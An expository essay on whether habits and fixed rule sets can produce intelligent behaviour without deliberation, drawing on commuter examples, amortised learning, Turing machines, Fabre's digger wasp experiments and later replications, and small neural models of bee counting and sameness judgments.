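# Whether fixed rules and habits can produce intelligent behaviour without deliberation

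## What separates rules, habits and deliberation

Animals, people and machines often act well without working anything out at the time. Evolution, practice or a programmer has already stored a response, and the situation triggers it. From the outside, this can look exactly like reasoning. Biologists, psychologists and computer scientists have all encountered this problem, mostly under different names, and have argued over how much of an intelligent agent's behaviour stored responses could explain. The argument quickly becomes muddled unless a few terms are used consistently, and an example with two travellers is enough to define them.

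Anna and Beth leave the same station every morning for the same office. Anna turns left because she always does. Beth stops at the exit, works out that going left will take eighteen minutes and going right twenty-one, and turns left. Someone who saw only the turn couldn't tell that Anna acted from habit and Beth deliberated.

Anna is acting on a habit, a learned response that a situation triggers whether or not she wants its outcome at that moment. The research review *Psychology of Habit* (Wood and Rünger, 2016) gives two defining features of habits: recurring cues in the surroundings activate the response, and short-term changes in the person's goals don't affect it. On the day Anna means to visit her sister, who lives to the right, she may be halfway to the office before she notices her mistake. Beth deliberates, which means she represents several options, or their consequences, at the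 time of choice and compares them before she acts.

A new colleague has neither Anna's practice nor Beth's knowledge of the streets, so Beth gives him a card: "Turn left at the exit. If the left-hand gate is shut, turn right." The card is a fixed rule set, a set of "in this situation, do this" instructions that stays the same during use. All three people also have what computer scientists call a policy, which is any mapping from situations to actions. A policy can be stored as a table, a list of rules or a neural network (a web of simple numerical units whose connections are adjusted by training). The term describes what an agent does in each situation, not how it arrives at the action, so Anna, Beth and the colleague have the same policy on ordinary mornings.

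### Complexity, adjustment and comparison

People who disagree about whether an animal or program is "really thinking" are often arguing about different things. One may be asking whether the behaviour is complex, another whether it adjusts to circumstances, and another whether the agent compared consequences when it chose. The answers to these questions can differ, and different observations are relevant to each.

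Complexity is the easiest to observe, since it is visible in the behaviour, but it is the weakest evidence of the mechanism. Halina, in *Kinds of Intelligence*, retells the story of chickens that played tic-tac-toe against paying customers in American arcades in the 1970s and seldom lost. One beat the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who had trained the couple behind the act. The chicken had learned only to peck a switch when a light flashed, and an electronic circuit then chose the move.

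An experimenter can test whether behaviour adjusts by changing the situation and watching what happens. The standard example of behaviour that fails to adjust is the digger wasp, which repeats its routine each time someone moves its prey. Halina reports that many researchers treat flexibility in reaching goals as the mark of intelligence, and it is a better mark than complexity. Gilbert Ryle distinguishes intelligence from habit by a slower kind of adjustment, in which each performance alters the next. But an agent can adjust without comparing anything. In *Instinctive Reactions*, Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, starts from rules of the form "If this, Do that". "If you see food, eat it" is a bad rule, because an animal that followed it would never stop eating. "If you are hungry and you see food, eat it" is better, because it adjusts to the animal's needs. When several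 rules match at once, the agent can use the highest-ranked one, the one that worked most recently, or one picked at random. None of this involves prediction, which Minsky adds with three-part rules of the form "If this, Do that, Then expect this result". A person can apply these rules several times over to imagine a plan before carrying out any of it.

Whether the agent compared consequences is the hardest of these to establish, because observers can't see the comparison. Psychologists test for it with outcome devaluation, in which they make a reward unwanted and check whether the trained action stops at once. Wood and Rünger describe a version with stale popcorn. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate more of it in a cinema than people with a weak habit did, even when they disliked it. People with the same strong habit ate little when they watched music videos in a meeting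 room. The popcorn tasted equally bad in both places, so the cinema setting presumably triggered the eating.

Failing this test is more informative than passing it. Someone who keeps eating what she dislikes is not letting the outcome govern the action. An animal that stops eating once it is full may have weighed up the next mouthful, or it may just be following Minsky's hunger rule, whose condition no longer holds. A pass rules out the crudest sort of habit but not a well-written rule.

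Another clue is how much information someone gathers before choosing. In a study that Wood and Rünger cite, people with strong habits of cycling or driving looked up less information before a series of travel decisions, considered fewer alternatives, and biased their searches towards their usual choice. When experimenters in a related study drew people's attention to the decision process, they chose alternatives more often for a while, then drifted back to their usual choice. So a real commuter is seldom purely Anna or purely Beth. Habit can determine which option a commuter favours, but they may still deliberate a little before choosing.

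### Deliberation by fixed rules

Deliberation can itself consist of following fixed rules, as Beth's arithmetic shows. If she turns left, she walks for six minutes and takes a bus for twelve, which makes eighteen. If she turns right, she walks for four minutes, waits for seven and takes a tram for ten, which makes twenty-one. Every morning she follows the same procedure of adding up the times for each route, remembering the totals and taking the route with the smaller one. When a notice at the exit warns that the left-hand bus will take five minutes longer, the total for that route rises to twenty-three, and she turns right. She needs no rule about slow buses, because her existing rules give a new answer when one of the numbers in her memory changes.

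Multiplication brings out the difference between having an answer and having a procedure. What is 17 × 24? Someone who has memorised the products of all two-digit numbers looks up the pair and says 408. That is a rule table, a policy with a separate response for every possible situation, and it has 8,100 entries (or 4,095, if 17 × 24 and 24 × 17 share one). Most people use paper:

1. Multiply 17 by the 4. Seven fours are 28, so write 8 and carry 2; one four is 4, and the carried 2 makes 6. The first row is 68.
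2. Multiply 17 by the 2, which stands for 20, so write a 0 first. Seven twos are 14, so write 4 and carry 1; one two is 2, and the carried 1 makes 3. The second row is 340.
3. Add the rows. 68 and 340 make 408.

The written method also depends on memorised tables, but only for single digits. It needs a hundred products, a hundred sums and a few instructions about columns and carrying, and these never change either. The method adds a place to keep intermediate results (the carried 2, the 68) and applies the same rules again to what is already on the page. It is slower, but it works for numbers of any length, whereas the memorised table would need 810,000 entries for three-digit numbers alone.

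A Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, is an extreme case of following fixed rules. It reads one symbol at a time from a tape. For each combination of symbol and internal state, a fixed instruction specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can simulate any other when given a suitable description of it on the tape. According to the survey *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011), Claude Shannon asked in 1956 how small a universal machine could be, and Minsky found one in 1962 with seven states and four symbols. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later found smaller ones. *What can we learn from universal Turing machines?* (2021) describes one of theirs, with six states, four symbols and 23 instructions. It simulates another system of computation, which can in turn simulate any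 Turing machine. With enough tape and time, these 23 instructions can therefore compute anything a computer can, including a comparison of two routes to an office.

Some of the real rules are on the tape, and the 23 instructions do nothing of interest with a blank one. But the machine rewrites its tape and then acts on what it has written, unlike a person reading answers off a finished table. The instructions can't be reduced indefinitely, since no machine with three states and two symbols is universal. Universal machines can also be slow. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* recounts that for many years the smallest ones seemed to be exponentially slow, which would make them of little use to an animal fleeing a predator.

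The important difference is therefore between applying rules once per action and applying them repeatedly to stored intermediate results. The repeated process is deliberation when those results represent options or their consequences and comparing them decides the action. Long multiplication also applies rules repeatedly to stored results, but it isn't deliberation because it compares no options. The most familiar example of deliberation in computing is search, which generates possible future sequences of actions and compares where they lead, as a conventional chess program does with moves and replies. A search program's rules are as fixed as those on the colleague's card.

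### Paying for a choice in advance

Anna's left turn takes almost no thought this morning, though it may once have taken a good deal. In her first weeks she perhaps tried both ways, timed them and settled on the better one, and the habit preserves the result. Researchers call this amortisation, a term borrowed from accounting. Evolution or training does most of the computation in advance, so that acting later needs little. This fits Wood and Rünger's account, in which habits form while people repeat an action in pursuit of a goal and afterwards depend less and less on that goal.

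Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, put the distinction into mathematics for programs that learn from reward. In a simplified form, let J(s, a) stand for how well action a turns out in situation s. An iterative method waits for a situation to arise and then looks for the best action in that one:

for each s as it arises, choose the a that maximises J(s, a).

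An amortised method does its work once, over a collection D of training situations. It adjusts the parameters φ of a function f, typically a neural network, that turns situations into actions:

choose the φ that maximises the average of J(s, f(s; φ)) over all s in D.

After that, choosing an action in any situation only requires evaluating f. But training makes f good on average across the situations in D, and guarantees nothing about a situation unlike any of them. An iterative method works on the case at hand, so it has a better chance with an unfamiliar one, provided its model of the world is right. *World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict their surroundings, describes the same tradeoff, in which searching at decision time takes more computation but lets the agent recover from errors in its stored policy.

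The function could return a whole sequence of movements instead of just one. Millidge and colleagues liken such "amortised plans" to the fixed action patterns that biologists describe in animals, where one cue triggers a long routine. They also suggest combining the methods by starting from the stored answer and computing further only where that answer is likely to be poor.

Good results do not show which method produced them. *LePlanner* (2026) presents a largely amortised controller and compares it with a search planner. On PushT, a block-pushing task, the amortised controller succeeded in 88 to 94% of trials, depending on how often it replanned, while the search planner ranged from 34% to 90%. At the top of that range, success rates alone cannot distinguish the two, so the comparison turns to how long each decision takes and how many times the controller queries its model of the world.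 Similarly, timing Anna and Beth at the station exit would distinguish them better than mapping their routes.

The deliberation that went into forming a habit may not have been enough. In February 2014 a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for some or all of two days, and many commuters had to find another way to work. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, tracked regular travellers through their electronic tickets and found that some never went back to their old route. The news outlet London Centric puts the share at around 5% of Underground commuters. Those people had presumably been taking a worse route for months or years. Larcom and colleagues blame too little experimenting and poor information, particularly the Tube map, on which distances correlate at only 0.22 with distances on the ground. The strike is therefore not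 a clean test of habit, because a commuter who had deliberated carefully over that map could have ended up on the same bad route.

### When the steps are hidden

Explicit deliberation is deliberation in steps that someone else can observe, such as written reasoning or a programmed search. Beth can add up her minutes in her head while an onlooker sees at most a pause, so she may have compared options even if she wrote nothing down.

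It is also a mistake to assume that a neural network deliberates only when it writes out its reasoning. A language model, which is a network trained to continue text, can write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Without one, it does no explicit deliberation, but it may still deliberate during a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output with a fixed number of steps. Each layer passes its results to the next, so a single forward pass applies fixed operations to intermediate results several times, and some of those results could represent future events. Look-ahead is the broader term for using information about future states to choose the present action, whether by search or inside a network. If the network also represents alternatives and compares them, it is deliberating, for as many steps as its layers allow.

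A network trained on the moves of a game-playing program that searches ahead might have learned only which move goes with which position, or it might have learned a short internal version of the search. In either case it would respond immediately and could play well from familiar positions. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing the network on unfamiliar positions or by examining the intermediate results inside it.

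## The digger wasp and the fixity of instinct

Biologists have long put animals into unfamiliar situations to find out what lies behind their behaviour. In one of the best-known examples, from 1938, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, two founders of ethology (the study of animal behaviour under natural conditions), described how a greylag goose retrieves an egg that has rolled out of her nest. She stretches out her neck, hooks her bill over the far side of the egg and pulls it back towards her. If someone takes the egg away after she has started, she keeps drawing her bill back to the nest with nothing under it.

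Ethologists call such a movement a fixed action pattern. A particular stimulus, in this case a roundish object just outside the nest, sets off a sequence of movements that hardly varies and runs to its end even if the object has gone. Only part of the goose's behaviour fits this description. As she pulls, she also moves her bill from side to side to stop the egg from slipping away, and these corrections stop if the egg disappears, though the pull continues. Evolution has in effect stored the whole pull in advance, and the pull fails only if the egg vanishes halfway, which must be rare in the wild.

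### Moving the cricket

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* digs a burrow, hunts for a cricket, paralyses it with her sting and drags it home. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in alone, comes out, takes the cricket by its antennae and pulls it inside. Then she lays an egg beside it, closes the burrow and flies away. The cricket is still alive, so it stays fresh until the larva hatches and eats it. NC State University's *Case Study*, a web page for students, presents this as a series of fixed action patterns.

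Jean-Henri Fabre, a French naturalist, interfered with the routine in an experiment he published in 1879. While a wasp was underground, he moved her cricket a few inches away. She came out, found it, brought it back to the entrance and went in again alone. Fabre moved it again and she did the same. He did this forty times with one wasp, and wrote that "her persistence vanquished mine". He also tried it on *Tachytes*, a digger wasp that hunts locusts, and reports in *More Hunting Wasps* that she too kept going down alone, however often he moved her prey.

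The wasp's mistake isn't the goose's. The goose carries on as though the egg were still there, but the wasp notices that the cricket has moved and fetches it. She responds to the change, and her response puts her back at an earlier step. Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's who studied a related wasp in the 1930s, described the routine as a chain in which each link normally creates the condition for the next. Four rules would be enough to produce the last part of it:

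- If you reach the burrow with prey, put it down by the entrance.
- If you have just put prey down, go into the burrow and come out again.
- If you come out and the prey is where you left it, drag it in.
- If you come out and the prey is missing, find it and take it to the burrow.

On an ordinary day the wasp needs only the first three rules. When Fabre moves the cricket, she has to fetch it. She then arrives at her burrow with prey again, so she puts it down and goes in, because none of the rules depends on how often she has already been inside.

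### How the wasp became "sphexish"

The digger wasp became famous through writers who didn't study wasps. Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote from book to book in *The Sphex story*. Dean Wooldridge, an American engineer, told it in a popular book about the brain in 1963, comparing the wasp's behaviour to subroutines stored in a computer. Douglas Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge's passage in *Scientific American* in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behaviour that only seems intelligent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for thirty years, and asked in 1984 whether people might be sphexish too. Others repeated it as a fact about insects. Kim Sterelny, for example, wrote in 1990 that *Sphex* has "a single, invariable behaviour pattern".

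Wooldridge seems to have taken the story from *The Science of Life* (1931), by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, who likened the wasp's actions to a set of cog-wheels. The same paragraph describes an American *Sphex* that dragged her prey straight into her burrow after a few trials, but Wooldridge left her out. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the story hard to check for readers who knew more about computers than about insects.

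Keijzer offers two guesses about why the story lasted. The first is that it suits opposite philosophies. Fabre, who believed that God had created each species with its instincts, could use it to set insects apart from creatures with minds, while Wooldridge and Dennett could use it to argue that minds are mechanisms too. The second is that people readily see things as agents but stop when they find they can control them. In one experiment he cites, moving shapes no longer looked alive to viewers who could start the display themselves. The wasp likewise seems to be an agent until the experimenter takes control of her, and then seems to be a machine.

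### What other experimenters found

Fabre's own results were mixed. In his first colony, every wasp he tested kept repeating the visit. In a second colony of the same species, one wasp took the cricket straight down into the burrow after two or three trials, and her neighbours did the same after more or fewer trials. At another site the next day, the wasps repeated the visit every time. Fabre decided that the wasps that kept repeating the visit were normal and the others exceptional, but he did not explain why.

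George and Elizabeth Peckham, American entomologists who accepted Darwin's theory and saw variation everywhere in wasps, repeated the test around 1900. Baerends, Walter Teschner, the Ribis and Jane Brockmann tried it later. Keijzer collects their results:

| Experimenter | Wasp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre (1879), first colony | Yellow-winged *Sphex* | No wasp broke the loop; one made forty repeats |
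| Fabre, second colony | Yellow-winged *Sphex* | Wasps broke the loop, the first of them after two or three trials |
| The Peckhams (1900) | Great golden digger wasp | One wasp broke the loop on three different days, after about four repeats on two of them and seven on the last |
| Baerends (1941) | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty repeats, then the wasp broke the loop |
| Teschner (1959) | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty repeats |
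| Teschner | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Three or four repeats at most |
| Teschner | *Podalonia affinis* | Fifteen repeats by the one wasp tested |
| Ribi and Ribi (1979) | *Sphex cognatus* | "Several" repeats |
| Brockmann (1985) | Great golden digger wasp | Of 31 wasps, 12 completed all fifteen repeats, 10 broke the loop, 5 gave up searching for the prey and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

Brockmann's test is much the best of these. She put the prey in fifteen positions in random order, two to eight centimetres from the entrance and in four directions, and finished by putting it exactly where the wasp had left it. The wasps always took it in from that last position, so even the twelve that went through the loop fifteen times were not permanently trapped in it. When she retested fourteen wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke out of it.

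The Peckhams tested a single wasp of the same species and ended a popular book by presenting her as evidence against Fabre. She broke the loop every time. But if she had understood what was happening, one would expect her to break it sooner with practice, and on the last day she took longer than before.

Teschner saw a more inventive wasp nesting on a steep sandy slope. Six times her caterpillar slid away before she could turn round and grab it. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned. This is a single observation, and a lucky fumble could look the same, but it goes against the idea that she had only one way of doing the job.

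Baerends and Teschner agreed about the twenty repeats, and both concluded that the wasps' behaviour was partly fixed and partly variable. Baerends stressed the fixity, which suited his theory that an internal state limits the animal to a small set of actions, while Teschner stressed the variability.

### Why the wasp goes in first

The repeated visit may be useful, though it looks pointless to an observer who knows that a person moved the cricket. The wasp has left her burrow unguarded to look for missing prey, and something may have got in. Teschner's wasps lived among parasites, and according to the Encyclopedia of Life, great golden digger wasps fight rivals they meet in their burrows. A wasp that backs in with a heavy insect without looking first may therefore be taking a risk.

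Other explanations for the visit are mechanical. Some *Ammophila sabulosa* turn round inside the burrow, and the visit gets them into position to pull the prey in. To skip it, they would have to learn to turn at the entrance. Teschner pointed out that Fabre never recorded whether his wasps turned inside, so they may have repeated the visit partly because they needed to turn round. Brockmann thought the visit was "almost certainly" an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards.

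Prey also goes missing without human interference. Brockmann listed six natural causes, and on the slopes Teschner studied, caterpillars slid away by themselves. A wasp that fetches the prey and checks the burrow again will therefore usually do well. If she seldom loses the same prey more than once or twice, natural selection has had little opportunity to favour wasps that stop checking after the tenth time. Amortised policies are usually weak in situations like this, which seldom arose while the policy was being formed.

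Selection might have kept the visit for these reasons, but they don't show that the wasp weighs the danger of parasites against the time she loses. A wasp that followed the four rules above would gain the same benefits without representing any of them.

### Nine nests at once

Baerends also found that females of the species he studied, which biologists now usually call *Ammophila pubescens*, look after several burrows at a time, with one larva in each, and bring more caterpillars as the larvae grow. This finding got far less attention outside biology. Rosenheim (2025) notes that researchers have documented such "progressive provisioning" in only a handful of *Ammophila* species. More commonly, the female brings all the food in one period, usually before the egg hatches.

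Baerends replaced natural burrows with plaster ones that he could open, and changed the number of caterpillars inside. The wasp first visited a nest without carrying prey, then adjusted her deliveries to the size of the larva and the food remaining. That one inspection affected what she brought for the rest of the day and even the next day. Yet the same wasp could repeat her routine twenty times when Baerends moved her caterpillar.

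Jeremy Field, Charlie Savill and William Foster studied the species on a heath in Surrey and published their results in *Current Biology* in 2025. According to their abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*, females remembered the locations of up to nine nests at once. The burrows are in bare sand, often among hundreds belonging to other females. Even so, the University of Exeter reports that only 1.5% of 1,293 food deliveries, or about nineteen, went to another female's nest.

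The wasps found their nests at least partly by landmarks. When the researchers swapped the plugs of soil and stones that close the burrows, the females went to the right places without hesitating, so they weren't relying on the look or smell of their own plugs. They fed their young roughly in order of age, without first opening the nests to check which larvae were hungry. Cosmos reports that a mother picked the eldest in 81% of cases. If a larva died, she laid a new egg in the nest and moved it to the back of the queue. She was more likely to feed her young out of order when she had more of them, or after a death had changed the sequence, as one would expect if memory limited her performance.

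While mothers were preparing their burrows, the researchers swapped some of their caterpillars for larger ones. The mothers with larger caterpillars waited longer before bringing more food, and used the time to start other nests. According to the abstract, they waited because they had gone back, checked the larva's needs directly and acted on what they found. Field says in the university's press release that the wasps can remember "what they fed them", but this result is no evidence that they remembered the size of the first meal. The study does provide evidence that they remember where their nests are and whose turn it is to be fed.

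Field and his colleagues doubt that the wasps checked because their brains couldn't hold the information. Mothers relied on memory when opening a nest would have exposed the larva to parasites, and looked again when the risk was lower. Looking may also keep a mother from raising another female's young. Field, Savill and Foster (2023), in *Brood parasites that care*, found that females of this species enter the nests of unrelated females and replace the egg with their own. The owner may then replace that egg, and the exchange can go on for up to eight rounds.

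Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, tested the effect of an inspection by offering wasps a free caterpillar. Of 25 wasps about to inspect a nest, 22 refused it, while 21 of 25 that had just finished an inspection took it, even though the inspection often lasted less than a minute. All the wasps beginning to dig a burrow refused a caterpillar, and 30 of 33 that had finished digging accepted one.

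Oi and colleagues conclude that acceptance depends on what the wasp learns inside. But they would have got much the same figures if the visit itself switched her from refusing to accepting, whatever she found there. Baerends' plaster nests are better evidence on this point, because the wasps changed their deliveries when he changed the contents. Oi and colleagues also compared gene activity in the wasps' brains, and found that genes connected with learning and memory were more active during inspection than in the other phases. They had only four brains from inspecting wasps, so that result needs repeating.

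### What a good memory leaves open

Fixed rules could still produce the digger wasp's varying order of visits to her nests. Mongabay's *A Mother's Day lesson from a digger wasp* (2026) concludes that the mother "is not simply acting on instinct in a fixed sequence". That is a fair description of her timetable, since the order of visits depends on which larvae are alive and how old they are. But fixed rules can use memory, just as the fixed steps of long multiplication use the digits already on the page. A wasp that followed the rule "feed the nest at the front of the queue, and put a nest with a new egg at the back" would adjust to deaths without any change in the rule.

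*Induced parental care in a poison frog* reports that tadpoles on an adult's back are enough to trigger a stereotyped sequence in which the frog heads for a pool, inspects it, leaves the tadpoles there and goes home. Although the sequence is fixed, the frog relies on long-term memory to find these places.

Field says researchers don't yet know how the wasp keeps track of whose turn is next. *The function of episodic memory in animals* lists some ways an animal might store when something happened, including the time of day, the time that has passed since, and the event's position in a sequence. A wasp could remember the order in which she laid her eggs, or her memory of each nest could fade at a steady rate, so that her faintest memory was of the nest with the eldest offspring.

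Simple learning rules could supply a memory of that kind. *Remembering the “when”* (2026) presents models in which connections between units strengthen when the units are active together. In a simulation of birds hiding three kinds of food about 20,000 times across 1,000 possible places, the models kept track of which food was where and how long it had been there. Nobody has shown that wasps use anything similar. Researchers have proposed small neural circuits to explain some bee behaviour, but not the wasp's timetable.

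Whether the wasp deliberates depends on how she chooses which nest to provision. If she recalls several nests, compares the ages of the larvae and then flies to the eldest, she is deliberating, though only about which nest to choose and not about the consequences of each choice. If an internal signal for one nest reaches a threshold and sends her there, she isn't deliberating, because she doesn't compare that nest with any other. With either mechanism, she would usually feed the eldest first and make more mistakes when she had more young.

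### What a loop can prove

Forty repeats don't prove that a wasp would have repeated the routine a forty-first time. Of the 22 wasps in Brockmann's test that either completed all fifteen trials or broke the routine, 12 (55%) completed them. If a wasp had no memory of earlier trials and a constant 4% chance of skipping the visit on each one, she would have about a 54% chance (0.96¹⁵) of getting through fifteen trials and about a 20% chance (0.96⁴⁰) of getting through forty. Real wasps can't all have the same 4% chance, given how much Fabre's colonies differed. But the calculation shows that a wasp can repeat the routine many times and still be able to break it, and that she can break it without having understood anything about her situation.

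The loop shows a gap at one point in the routine. Each time the experimenter restores the same situation, the wasp responds in the same way, so whatever she has retained from the last visit isn't changing what she does next. She may not remember that the burrow was empty a minute ago, or she may remember but not use that information here. This finding can't be generalised to the rest of her behaviour, because *Ammophila pubescens* can repeat the visit twenty times and still keep nine nests in mind.

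A loop doesn't show that an animal isn't deliberating, either. Any deterministic procedure repeats itself when it restarts from the same state, however many options it compares. Beth, the commuter who works out both routes every morning, will turn left forty mornings in a row if the travel times don't change. A chess program that searches thousands of positions will choose the same move every time someone sets up the same board, unless its programmer has given it a random element or a record of earlier games.

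## How small rule sets let insects count, navigate and build

To find out whether an animal compares options, researchers need to know what procedure it follows, and for most behaviour they can only guess. But for a few insect skills, someone has proposed a procedure short enough to write down and test. Bees choose cards by the number of shapes on them, desert ants run straight home after a winding search for food, ant colonies settle on the shorter of two paths, and termites build pillars and walls without a plan. The proposed rules are few and the evidence for them is uneven, and researchers often learn more from the cases where the rules fail than from those where they work.

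### Counting by flying past

Honeybees and bumblebees can learn that a card with two shapes on it offers sugar and a card with four does not. People take in such small numbers at a glance. Vasas and Chittka (2018), in *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, modelled how an insect might distinguish them with only four neurons. They used recorded flight paths, in which a bee hovers one or two centimetres from the card and passes over the shapes one after another. At that distance, a nerve cell with a 60-degree field of view covers a patch about two centimetres across, so the bee's brain receives a series of flickers as dark and pale areas go by.

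The model has four simulated neurons:

- A brightness neuron responds whenever the light in front of the bee changes.
- A recent-change neuron gets a strong signal from the brightness neuron and holds it for a while, so any change drives it close to its maximum.
- A counter neuron gets the same signal weakly and also holds it, so its activity goes up a little with each change.
- An evaluation neuron subtracts the counter's activity from that of the recent-change neuron. Its output falls as more shapes go by.

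For a bee that has learned to choose two shapes and avoid four, the rule is to leave the card if the evaluation drops below about 0.8, which happens once she has passed more than three shapes. If she finishes the scan before that happens, she lands. Either decision resets the circuit. Reversing the rule, so that she lands if the evaluation drops that low and leaves otherwise, makes her choose the larger number.

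The counter leaks. Suppose, using invented figures, that each shape adds 1 to it and a tenth of the total drains away before the next shape. After one to six shapes, the counter stands at 1, 1.9, 2.71, 3.44, 4.10 and 4.69. Because the steps get smaller, any noise in the signal makes larger numbers harder to tell apart. The total also depends on the bee's speed. If the bee moves more slowly and 19% drains away between shapes, the counter reaches only 3.00 after four, which is closer to the normal reading for three. Vasas and Chittka therefore predict that bees will undercount if something delays them in the middle of a scan.

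The model reproduced the landings and rejections of a real bee that had learned to choose two. In a harder task, where bees had to choose the smaller or larger of two numbers, it distinguished numbers up to a limit between four and six. Its accuracy improved as the numbers got further apart, as Weber's law predicts. It also ranked an empty card as the smallest, and did so better than living bees, which failed to choose zero over two.

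The circuit scores only the card in front of the bee, and she lands or moves on. It never compares two cards, so by the definition used here she is not deliberating. Another prediction is that a bee with this circuit could learn to choose the smallest or the largest of three numbers but never the middle one, because a single threshold can't isolate a value with others on both sides.

MaBouDi, Samadi Galpayage Dona and colleagues (2020), in *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns*, tested whether bees inspect shapes one at a time. They trained forty bumblebees, in four groups, to tell one shape from three or two from four. Two groups found sugar on the smaller number and the other two on the larger. They then filmed each bee for two minutes without rewards, in which time she inspected about 32 patterns. Bees hovered longer in front of patterns with more shapes,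 whether they then landed or left, and they went back to a shape they had already inspected in under 1% of cases.

The bees' behaviour only partly matches the model. Bees accepted a four-shape pattern after hovering over an average of 2.5 shapes, and a one-shape pattern after an average of 0.5. Shapes counted only if the bee stayed in front of them for more than a fifth of a second, so these averages may leave out quick looks. A bee choosing between two and four can also stop at three, since that already rules out two. But MaBouDi and colleagues accept that bees may take in two shapes at once, and suggest testing this by flashing patterns on a screen too briefly for a bee to fly along them.

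Four neurons are also too few for the task, because the circuit gives the right answer only if the bee passes each shape once, and none of the four keeps track of the shapes she has visited. Vasas and Chittka expect her working memory to do that. They set the strengths of the connections themselves, did not test the circuit on a wider range of input, and for the harder task assumed an ideal flight path because nobody had recorded the real ones. Rapp, Nawrot and Stern (2020), in *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron*, point out that setting the strengths by hand leaves open how a bee could learn them. They trained one simulated neuron to fire once for every handwritten "1" in a picture of mixed digits. After about four passes through the training pictures it was right 48% of the time, while a conventional image-recognition network was right 41% of the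 time after 200 passes. However, that neuron has 10,000 inputs from a simulated visual system, so the model is more complex than "a single neuron" suggests.

### Number, or something that goes with it

Bees might pass these tests without registering number at all. A card with more shapes usually also has more edge, a larger outline around the whole group, and more alternation between light and dark (higher spatial frequency). MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, trained twenty honeybees on cards from a well-known experiment on number and zero. In a test with new shapes, 71.3% of choices followed the number rule. The researchers then paired cards that had two shapes each but differed in the other three cues. Bees relying on number should have shown no preference, but about two-thirds of their choices followed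 those cues. When the card with fewer shapes had higher values on all three of the other cues, only 36.7% of choices followed the number rule.

The same study includes a nine-neuron model that learns from spatial frequency alone. The model reproduced the main results of the original experiment, including the treatment of an empty card as the lowest value.

*Stimuli that fit* (Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues, 2026) is a reply from a group that includes all five researchers behind the original experiment. They argue that the critics left out the low spatial frequencies on which bee vision depends. When they recalculated the cards' properties with those frequencies included, spatial frequency no longer explained the bees' choices. Mirko Zanon says in Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test* that "what remains is actual sensitivity to number". The reply may be right about spatial frequency,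 and it weakens the nine-neuron model. It does less to explain why living bees chose against number in the control tests, where the amount of edge and the size of the outline also differed.

Part of the disagreement is about what to call counting. MaBouDi and colleagues say that a bee could succeed by adding up changes as she flies past the shapes, which needs no true sense of number. The four-neuron circuit adds up changes in this way. Whether or not this is called counting, the bee's ability is limited. Gross, Pahl and colleagues (2009), in *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, found that bees trained to tell two from three could also tell three from four without further training, but not four from five, four from six or five from six.

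### "Same" and "different"

Recognising that two things are the same, whatever they are, seems to require an abstract idea. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues showed honeybees a pattern at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze and then a choice of two patterns, one in each arm. Some bees got sugar for choosing the pattern they had just seen, and others for choosing the other one. After 60 trials the bees chose correctly about 75% of the time, and they did about as well with patterns they had never seen.

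Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network*, explain this with a form of fatigue. The bee's brain has a large population of neurons called Kenyon cells, which respond up to 50% less when a stimulus is repeated within a few minutes. In the model, the response to a repeated pattern is 70% of normal. A small group of relay neurons adds up the activity of all the Kenyon cells and fires only if the total is above a threshold, which only a new pattern exceeds. When the relay neurons fire, they inhibit the output that makes the bee enter the arm.

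Learning consists of adjusting the strength w of that inhibition. When the bee enters an arm while the relay neurons are active, w changes by

Δw = −0.03 × (R − 2/3),

where R is 1 if she finds sugar and 0 if she doesn't. In training for "same", a bee that chooses the new pattern finds nothing, so w goes up by 0.02 and new patterns become less attractive. In training for "different", the same choice brings sugar, w goes down by 0.01, and new patterns become more attractive. The relay neurons respond to the total and not to any particular pattern, which is why the lesson carries over to patterns the bee has never seen. When Cope and colleagues switched off learning in this pathway, the carry-over disappeared.

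The simplest version of the model has five units. The full version, which can also learn ordinary associations between a smell or sight and a reward, has about 5,000, nearly all of them Kenyon cells. Both versions have only a strong response and a weak one, and nothing in either represents sameness. If real bees work this way, they should treat a new pattern as familiar when it happens to excite the Kenyon cells weakly.

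The model leaves out some of what bees can do. Giurfa's bees transferred "same" from smells to sights, which Cope and colleagues don't reproduce, and the model bee doesn't have to find her way about the maze or recognise a pattern from different angles. The fatigue wears off, so the model works only when the second pattern follows soon after the first. Bees have the same limitation, but capuchin monkeys don't, so monkeys presumably judge sameness another way. Nobody has confirmed the mechanism in a living bee, and the review *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* calls identifying the real circuits the essential task for the future.

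### Running home

Bees can use the number of landmarks they pass to find food, though they usually rely more on distance. *Counting insects* (Skorupski, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2018) describes how Lars Chittka and Karl Geiger trained honeybees in the 1990s to fly 262.5 metres to a feeder between the third and fourth of a row of yellow tents. The researchers then moved the tents closer together, so that a bee flying the original distance would stop between the fourth and fifth. About three-quarters of the bees flew the original distance, and a quarter stopped after the third tent.

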